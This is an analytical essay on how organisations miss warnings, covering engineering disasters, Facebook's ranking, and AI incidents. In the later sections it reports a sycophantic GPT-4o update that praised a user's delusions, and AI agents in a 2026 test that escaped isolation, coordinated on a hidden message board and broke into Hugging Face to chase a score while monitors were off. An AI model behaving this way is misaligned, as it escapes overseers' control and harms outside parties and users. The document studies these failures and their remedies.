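Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether other errors could send unwanted orders to the market. This was a reasonable response to a test data problem, but less so if the incident showed that Knight could not stop a malfunctioning system.

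### Misses at all four stages

Each company or agency failed at more than one of the four stages.

| Case | Nobody imagined it | Nobody measured it | The warning did not reach those who decide | They did not act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Columbia* | Managers believed that foam could not break the carbon panels | NASA took no pictures of the wing in orbit | The spoken summary left out most of the engineers' doubts | Managers kept flying without fixing the foam |
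| 737 MAX | Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds | Boeing did not update its safety analysis for the larger tail movement | Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change | The FAA left the MAX flying after the first crash |
| Uber | Designers did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Uber did not properly assess the risk of relying on one operator | Uber had no safety division to collect staff concerns | Uber kept testing after employees objected |
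| Knight | Reviewers did not consider that the order router might malfunction | Nobody retested Power Peg or checked the eighth server | Staff did not read the 97 e-mails | After its 2011 loss, Knight fixed only one fault |

Every cell in the table is fairly easy to fill, which is a reason for caution. Any large organisation has unread messages and tests that nobody ran, and an investigator with enough records will find some at each stage. The table does not show which miss mattered most. Boeing's outdated analysis probably mattered more than its assumption about pilots. At Knight, one automatic limit on losses could have made the other mistakes far less costly.

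The evidence that time pressure causes misses is strongest in the *Columbia* case and weakest in the Knight case. Better controls, or someone with the authority to stop work, might have prevented all four failures even on the same schedules.

### Judging a warning after the outcome

All of these investigators knew the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgement. He gave volunteers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and they gave that outcome a higher chance too.

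In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. An investigator therefore cannot remove hindsight bias simply by trying to be fair. But the experiment used brief accounts of unfamiliar events, so its percentages do not show how much hindsight will bias an inquiry with thousands of documents.

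The *Columbia* report may show the effect of hindsight. The board says that "in retrospect" the October 2002 foam loss was a "strong signal" that engineers ignored, and it says the same of severe debris damage to *Atlantis* in 1988. Before the accident, orbiters had returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and none had been lost because of foam. Ham's team first discussed *Columbia*'s foam strike after going through an overweight vehicle, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. The managers had to compare the foam strike with other problems without knowing the outcome that makes it stand out to readers now.

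Records written at the time are much less vulnerable to hindsight bias. Rocha wrote his unsent e-mail ten days before *Columbia* broke up, so he was already worried before the accident. But the records also show that he did not know the shuttle would be lost. Four days after writing the e-mail, he reported that the last part of the analysis had found no danger to the flight. At a meeting on 27 January, he and several other engineers agreed with that conclusion, although most of the engineers involved still wanted pictures. They knew that they were missing important information, but they did not know that the wing had a hole in it.

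Some criticisms hardly depend on hindsight. Before the accident, an engineer could have said that a formula tested on 3 cubic inches of debris was a poor guide to 1,200 cubic inches, and anyone at Knight could have seen that one technician was installing software without a check. Judgements about how alarming an e-mail should have seemed are less reliable. Knight's 97 messages look conspicuous in an official order, but the order does not include how many harmless messages the same people received on an ordinary morning.

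### The rushed projects that ended well

Accident reports also have the gap that Perrow complained of, since they leave out most of the projects that took similar risks and came to no harm. The *Columbia* investigation was unusual in covering some of these missing cases, because the board had NASA search its pictures for every loss of foam from the left bipod ramp. NASA found seven, two of which it had not noticed before the search, and on six of those flights the crew came home safely. One disaster in seven flights is compatible with a true risk from below 1% to above 50%.

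We can learn less about deadlines from the same search. In late 2002 NASA flew two missions while its staff were under pressure to meet the Node 2 date, and both landed safely. On the next flight, *Columbia* and its crew were lost. Three flights are far too few to show whether the schedule made a disaster more likely.

The official accounts of the other cases omit some natural comparisons. Investigators could compare Knight's software checks with those of any other broker that joined the New York exchange's new programme on its opening day. Other companies were testing self-driving cars in 2018, and some, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two operators. Airbus developed its new A320 in competition with the MAX, and the plane had no comparable pair of crashes in its first years of service. But Airbus had started first, so it may have been under less pressure.

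Comparing projects would also help with hindsight bias. Researchers could collect the records of rushed projects that failed and similar ones that succeeded, and end each file the day before the launch or accident. They could then ask engineers who did not know the outcomes to predict which projects would fail. If the engineers did little better than chance, the warnings in accident reports would be weaker evidence than they seem. If they did well, somebody in the original organisation could probably have predicted the failure too. The study would have to leave out famous cases such as *Columbia*, because most engineers would recognise them.

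### Systems that do not learn in operation

These cases provide no direct evidence about how a team handles a self-optimising system, because none of the systems involved learned in operation. MCAS and Knight's router followed fixed rules. Uber's engineers changed their software between versions, but the car did not teach itself to delay braking. *Columbia*'s foam was not a decision-making system.

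They do show what can happen when a system's behaviour goes beyond what its risk assessment covered. Boeing's engineers increased what MCAS could do, but the safety analysis was not updated to match. The board found a related gap at NASA, which had a process for repeating a hazard analysis after a design change but not after an unexpected event. A company with NASA's rule might never reassess a ranking system, because the system's learned behaviour changes while its code stays the same.

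Boeing, Uber and Knight also relied on people as the last defence, and gave them tasks that humans do badly. Boeing counted on pilots to react within seconds, Uber on one person to stay alert for hours, and Knight on staff to diagnose a fault during live trading. A platform that expects moderators or on-call engineers to catch a feed's side effects makes a similar assumption, which it can test in advance by secretly introducing harmless faults and timing the response.

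Restoring old software may help a learning system less than it seems. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing new code in a hurry. If a feed's engineers restored last month's model, users might have formed new habits by then, and creators might have changed what they produce to suit the new ranking. Nobody would have tested the old model in those conditions.

The biggest difference is in how the harm comes to light. The losses of a shuttle, two airliners, a pedestrian's life and $460 million were impossible to overlook, and each led to an official inquiry. If a feed gradually makes many people slightly more anxious, there may be no identifiable accident to prompt an investigation.

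## Company incident reports on recommender systems and AI models

When there is no official inquiry into a side effect, outsiders mostly learn about it from the company, or from employees who leak documents, talk to reporters or resign. Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the companies still choose most of what the public can read. Their accounts are valuable because some describe systems that actually optimised a score. Three cases are unusually well documented: a change to Facebook's feed in 2018, an update to ChatGPT in 2025, and a test of OpenAI's models that went wrong in 2026.

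### Facebook's points for anger

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) began ranking its feed by what it called meaningful social interactions. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time in contact with friends and family.

Facebook's proxy was a weighted count of responses. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. *The Wall Street Journal* described the scoring in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen had copied before she left the company.

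Under these rules, a post that starts an argument can easily outscore a friendly one. Suppose a holiday photo would attract 100 likes and two long comments, while a political post would attract 20 likes, 30 angry faces and 15 long comments. The photo scores 160 and the political post 620, although fewer people responded to it. Ignoring the angry faces would still leave the political post with 470 points, because most of its score comes from the long comments.

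Some side effects arose outside the software, as people changed what they posted. European political parties told Facebook that the new ranking pushed them towards attacking their opponents. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's data scientists reported in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, according to documents that *The Washington Post* described in 2021.

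Facebook was slow to correct this. An angry face had counted as five likes since 2017, and the company cut that to four in 2018. In 2019 employees proposed cutting it to one or zero, but the company did not adopt the change. In 2020 it cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the angry face to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

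A second proposal was to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook had already done this for political and health topics, and some staff wanted to extend it to all other topics. After a meeting in April 2020, an employee told colleagues that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it substantially reduced the interaction score, which was the proxy the change was meant to correct.

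Employees had foreseen the harm, measured it and told senior managers, so this was mainly a failure to act. Time pressure explains little of the delay, which lasted more than a year. Managers were also under production pressure and worried about losing engagement, which explains more of it, though that worry turned out to be mistaken in the case of the angry face.

Haugen chose which documents to copy, and reporters chose which to quote, so fixes made without argument may be missing from the published account. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The documents are weak evidence about Facebook's effect on society as a whole, but good evidence that its ranking favoured angry content and that people inside the company knew this.

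### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive acts. In one case cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model praised the user for speaking out. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

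OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, so only the checks on the combined model could have revealed the problem.

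The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up button used in training, so it partly measured whether the system had raised its score.

A hypothetical trial shows how a thumbs-up total can mislead. Out of 1,000 conversations, 950 are ordinary, and both versions of the model get a thumbs-up in 60% of them. In the other 50, the user describes a harmful plan. The old version objects and gets 10 thumbs-up, while the new one approves and gets 40. The total rises from 580 to 610, and the entire increase comes from conversations in which the new version approved a harmful plan.

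OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of that work had become part of the pre-launch checks. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and launched the model, which it has since called the wrong decision.

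The testers' remark may have been weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not explain how testers felt about the others. If they had been uneasy about every update, their unease in April was little evidence of a problem with that one. It is fairer to criticise OpenAI for having no test for sycophancy, because its published rules for its models already prohibited it.

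OpenAI did not mention the schedule in its explanation, so the evidence of time pressure comes from other sources. *Tech Brief*, written by four former US government technology officials, cites a *Financial Times* report of 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. *Tech Brief* also lists two products that the company launched that year before publishing their safety reports, and concludes that OpenAI released the GPT-4o update prematurely.

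The timing is suggestive, but none of this evidence concerns the review of this particular update. More days would have helped only if somebody had used them to test for flattery. Such testing need not have taken long, because Georgetown Law points to sets of test questions about sycophancy that anyone could download. The company seems to have skipped the test more because it had not decided to measure flattery than because it lacked the time.

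### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, to get a better test score. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

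The test scored agents for solving tasks but gave them no safe way to give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another without permission, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. The test's creators had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI looked into this as part of its investigation. According to the company, the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

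The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the message board |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
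| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
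| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage |

Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know it existed or why it mattered. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since OpenAI describes a failure to connect information and does not suggest that anyone hid it.

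The July responders also had a familiar category for what they found, a compromised service, so they removed the exposed passwords and rebuilt it. This fixed the fault but did not stop the agents from looking for a way out, and they found another within about a day of the restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later as a problem with how its models behaved. The company's technical report adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Turner had found the same difficulty in the disasters he studied.

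The most puzzling decision came on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats it as one of several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI does not explain the decision. There may be an innocent explanation, because a test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity when it is working properly. If earlier alerts of this kind had turned out to be harmless, the staff may have learned to expect them, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins. But this is a guess. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was careful or hurried.

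Waiting was more dangerous because the system was learning. OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The model trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. If staff had acted on the May observation, they might have changed what the model learned, as well as closing a security gap.

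### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of the coding agents employees used, but not these tests. The company had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the company's explanation that the test was meant to measure hacking ability. It also notes that OpenAI had declared a set of safeguards adequate one day before it disclosed what had happened without them.

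Although a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking, a monitor that only watches would not spoil it, so the purpose of the test does not explain why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says only that it had historically focused its monitoring on internal coding work.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system it had in July might have done worse, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. Even a timely alert might not have led the company to stop the test, which had continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

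### Where the evidence of haste comes from

OpenAI blames missing safeguards, weak escalation and the way it had trained the models. Neither of its August accounts mentions a deadline as a cause. The direct evidence of time pressure comes from a *New York Times* investigation, part of which appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees warned senior executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

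The reporters saw messages from before the incident, so hindsight cannot have shaped the warning, which concerned the same gap that later let the agents go unnoticed. But the newspaper chose which messages to describe, and the claim that nothing changed comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, includes the company's reply. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns, and recognises that it needs to improve faster.

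OpenAI says that staff saw something alarming but the information did not reach the leaders responsible, while the newspaper reports that senior executives were warned by e-mail and put the schedule first. Both accounts can be true, because the e-mails were about missing monitors in general and the later sightings were of particular agents. Better escalation would have helped with the sightings, but not with the e-mails, which senior executives had already received.

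The link between the deadline and the break-in is still indirect. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Pressure to finish testing one model could easily have affected how staff tested the other, but no published document shows that it did. The restart on 7 July, two days after responders opened the incident, may also reflect haste, or a belief that they had repaired the fault.

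Other former employees describe a general preference for speed. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people say staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some thought managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These accounts make a culture of haste more believable, but they concern protecting the company's secrets from spies, not containing its agents, and don't show what happened in the test. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, and a person familiar with the matter said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August.

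An outside review might have settled some of these questions. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. However, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins on the day of the restart and leaves out the May sighting, the decision of 27 June, the response to the outage and the executives' e-mails. The reviewers could therefore say much more about the agents than about the organisation.

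Similar incidents at other companies suggest that OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into real systems during tests, according to Axios. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic blamed its cases on misconfigured tests. Competition among these companies could explain the pattern, but it could equally be that the models became able to escape sooner than anyone had expected.

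### New rules for stopping a test

After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began to rewrite its procedures, and by late August some changes were in force while others were still under development.

- The company is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each kind is and which teams must respond.
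- It is specifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.
- Monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests.
- For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because a severe alert now stops the test unless somebody can show that there is no danger. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

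The rule's effect depends on how OpenAI classifies an alert. Staff who regard suspicious activity as a normal part of a hacking test might not rate it as severe, and then the 30 minutes would never start. When the limit does apply, it runs from the time responders receive the alert, and OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, even with both limits met. The company is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

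The restart rule has a similar weakness. Naming a person who must approve a restart creates the single decision point that self-optimising systems often lack, but that person could still approve one without knowing about earlier sightings. Whoever restarted the tests on 7 July would have needed to know about those in May and June.

Some evidence already suggests that stopping a run quickly is difficult. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of an essay by a former employee, describes a later failure in which a monitor raised an alarm but the training run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule already applied to that run, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

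### Trial and error

David Robinson, who wrote the essay, resigned from OpenAI and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had led work on transparency in the safety team. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) adds that he helped draft the company's framework for severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

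He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

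OpenAI had defended learning through deployment in its 2025 explanation of the GPT-4o update. It argued that nobody can predict every problem, that tests will sometimes lag behind what a company learns in practice, and that real use helps staff spot subtle changes in a model's behaviour. It made an exception for known severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, which it said it tests for extensively before a launch. After Robinson resigned, a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

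Robinson is right that repeated releases make some failure likely. If each of 12 launches had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46%. But any method that leaves some risk would eventually produce a failure, as happened in the nuclear industry with Three Mile Island and in aviation with the 737 MAX. His argument therefore depends more on how harmful the failures are than on how many there are. If a company halves its failure rate but each failure becomes ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as great.

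The GPT-4o update was a fairly favourable case for OpenAI's method because the flattery was crude enough for staff to see within two days of the full release that something was wrong. They restored the old version about two days later, but the model had already harmed people by encouraging their delusions. Milder flattery might have stayed in the product for months, because users would have kept pressing the thumbs-up button.

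The July incident fits the debate less well. The agents were not in a released product, and OpenAI was running the test to find out what safeguards a model would need. Critics of trial and error usually ask for testing before a launch, but here the test itself caused the damage. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants still applies, because plant operators have to treat a safety test as hazardous, which the staff at Chernobyl failed to do. OpenAI's defence applies less well, because it depends on a company being able to examine severe risks safely in advance.

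Robinson knew the company's launches first-hand and criticised a process he had helped to run. He was also arguing publicly for change, and his work on safety reports probably gave him a better view of launches than of research tests like the one in July. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to describe its failures as lessons already learned.

Facebook's experience raises a problem for OpenAI's position, whether or not the failures are severe. Learning through deployment works only if the company fixes the problems it finds. Facebook had run its feed for years, and its data scientists found the link between angry reactions and misinformation in 2019. The company took more than a year to stop rewarding those reactions, even though the change did not reduce user activity. A correction that did reduce activity would presumably have taken longer.

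## Studies of remedies

A remedy can help only if it addresses the stage at which a team goes wrong. Facebook's data scientists already knew that its ranking favoured angry posts, so a better way of imagining harms would have changed little. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for the first stage, imagining harms, perhaps because volunteers can try an exercise of this kind in under an hour. Remedies for the last stage are harder to test because a company has to give up some control over its launches.

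### Assuming that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method and sets out the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After briefing the team on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

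The premortem is meant to make doubts easier to voice. Klein describes a military software project in which one member said nothing during a long opening meeting, then pointed out in the premortem that the program would take hours to run on soldiers' laptops. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in support of the premortem. He writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment counted reasons and did not assess their quality. A team that listed 13 reasons instead of 10 would match the result even if the extra three were far-fetched.

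Later experiments often measured confidence. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott and her colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. According to Collins, a premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered more in the premortem group than in the others. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among 53 students assessing a cybersecurity plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and neither result shows that the students found the plans' real faults.

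The best test of whether premortems find real risks used 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Researchers randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, and expert judges scored their lists blind. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that people had missed in the historical case the scenario was based on.

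This is quite close to finding a side effect that nobody has imagined. But 101 people make only about 20 teams. Gallop also reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan* that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it showed no clear advantage in the others.

A team can name a risk and still do nothing about it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Teams commonly worried that their games were too complex, but few simplified them.

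*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a similar result from 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made participants less confident, but they did no more to improve their results than people who had not done one. They were also more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Engineers might similarly blame a feed's side effects on what users choose to click. However, the participants worked alone on personal goals, and a team with a manager may behave differently.

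The usual instructions may also be poorly suited to finding side effects. A team told that its new ranking system has failed will probably think of crashes and falling engagement. The leader could instead announce that engagement rose by 10% but the company withdrew the system a year later because of its effects on users. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

### Leveson's hazard analysis on a feed

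Leveson turned her theory of accidents as failures of control into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the procedure to systems that learn how to act by trial and error. It lists five steps, which might go as follows for a feed.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that users become lonelier, and the hazard is a feed that crowds out their friends. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, for example that friends' posts must make up at least 30% of the feed.
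2. Draw the control structure. The ranking model controls the feed and receives clicks as feedback. The engineers control the model, partly by pausing its automatic updates, and receive a yearly survey of users.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions that could lead to the hazard.
4. Work out why each one might happen.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

The third step is systematic because the analyst checks each action against a standard list of ways it can go wrong. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives such a list, and the table applies it to the engineers' power to pause updates.

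| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted when needed | Friends' posts fall below 30% and the engineers let the updates continue |
| Taken when it should not be | The engineers pause the updates while the model is recovering, which freezes the feed in a harmful state |
| Too late | The engineers pause the updates months after the fall |
| Too short | The engineers restart the updates before finding the cause |
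| Wrong content | The engineers pause the model that ranks videos, but a different model is pushing out friends' posts |

In the fourth step, the analyst might notice that the model updates every day while the survey runs once a year, so the model could change 365 times before the engineers saw any effect on users. A suitable requirement would be to measure friends' share of the feed every week and pause the updates automatically if that share fell below 30%. Checking each part of the original system for faults would not have revealed this gap, because every part was working.

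System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers a harm such as loneliness only if someone includes it in the first step. The method is better at tracing how a known kind of harm could occur than at identifying a new kind, so a team might do a premortem first.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, engineers go through each component, ask how it could fail and work out what would follow. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* notes that people often consider STPA able to find everything the older methods find and more. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) had a more modest result when it applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system. The two methods found almost all the same types of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. A single comparison cannot separate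 the effect of the methods from the skill of the people using them. Still, STPA's advantage with software seems relevant to self-optimising systems, where the trouble usually comes from software that is working correctly.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes Google's use of STPA on its own services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that in an early trial there, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that knowing of them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the people who wrote the trial's report had co-written a guide to STPA with Leveson. The trial also did not compare STPA with a different method given the same engineering time.

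According to BestHub's summary of Google's experience, a self-adjusting program that set computing quotas received wrong data in 2021 about how much a service was using, and set the service's quota far too low. The new quota took effect weeks later and caused a major outage. Anyone checking the program's data against actual use during those weeks would have had time to prevent the outage.

### Software that suggests harms

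Software can also help developers think of possible harms. An early tool, Farsight (2024), works alongside the program in which a developer writes instructions for a language model. According to *RiskLens* (2026), Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's project, then suggests possible uses, the people they could affect and the harms those people might suffer. The developer can edit all of these suggestions. Farsight's creators tested it with 42 people who build AI prototypes and found that the participants became better at identifying harms on their own.

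*RiskLens* describes several related tools. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could hurt different groups. ExploreGen suggests uses for a technology and classifies them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. BLIP collects accounts of technology's unwanted consequences from online articles. In a study with 15 computer science researchers, BLIP's creators found that it helped participants list more consequences, and more varied ones, than they could from memory or a web search.

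A longer list of harms may not lead to a better product. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) argues that earlier AI tools mostly offer suggestions without helping teams work together, and that nobody had established whether they improve the quality of assessments. The paper tested its own approach in ten workshops, which are closer to real teamwork than one person working at a screen.

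Tools that draw on past incidents also tend to miss gradual harms. People report a chatbot that insults a customer, but seldom one that slowly makes its users lonelier. A developer who relied on such reports could end up with a long list of sudden, visible failures and think the job was done.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) suggests asking, before development starts, whether the model can realistically perform well enough to be useful without doing harm. Suppose a platform wants to detect distressed users and would need to be right 99% of the time to avoid upsetting others. If its data can support only 80% accuracy, the team learns this before spending months on a system it will be reluctant to abandon.

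Outsiders can also supply ideas if they have some power. Kroll and colleagues describe ORES, a machine-learning project at Wikipedia in which community members could raise problems, examine test versions, adjust settings and relabel the training data. They resolved many errors and biases this way. Kroll and colleagues credit the whole arrangement around the software, which was meant to let the community make such changes. A company that invited comments but made every decision itself could not expect the same result.

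### Which near misses airlines learned from

Once a system is running, a near miss can provide the warning. Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley. Dillon and Tinsley also ran the near-miss experiments described earlier. Airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that were known to have caused accidents, but did not seem to learn from others.

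The researchers give the example of a Southwest Airlines 737 that ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had come in steeply and fast. Such landings had worked before, and each could have served as a warning, but only if somebody had treated it as a near miss.

These conditions are hard to meet with a new technology. A team cannot cite accidents of a kind that has not happened yet, and its company may have no category for slow harm to users, which is the gap Turner described. Creating the category in advance would take little effort. It is less certain whether staff would take it seriously without an accident behind it, because the study was observational and could not vary the airlines' categories.

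Counts of near misses are also difficult to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at four American airports recorded no collisions between aircraft on the ground, but it did record pairs of aircraft coming within three seconds of colliding. This happened 21 times in Atlanta and five times in Memphis. But for every 100,000 times that aircraft came near each other, it happened about 30 times in Memphis and about eight in Atlanta. A high rate could mean that an airport is dangerous or, as the researchers point out, that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together. Somebody has to investigate individual cases to find out which.

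Whether people report hazards also depends on what happens to them when they do. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, which have schemes to protect people who disclose hazards. They also recommend "chaos engineering", in which staff deliberately cause small failures in a live system to see how well it recovers. This lets a team practise without waiting for a near miss, though the team can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of.

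### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Barkett and colleagues propose that AI companies give safety staff the authority to halt a launch without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. These staff would have a separate reporting line, and managers would have to answer each of their objections in writing. Barkett and colleagues base the proposal on the history of *Challenger* and the 737 MAX, but they do not test it.

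Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning a team member to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the disagreement as part of a procedure. They argue that a concern reliably stops a launch only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, instead of reopening the argument each time.

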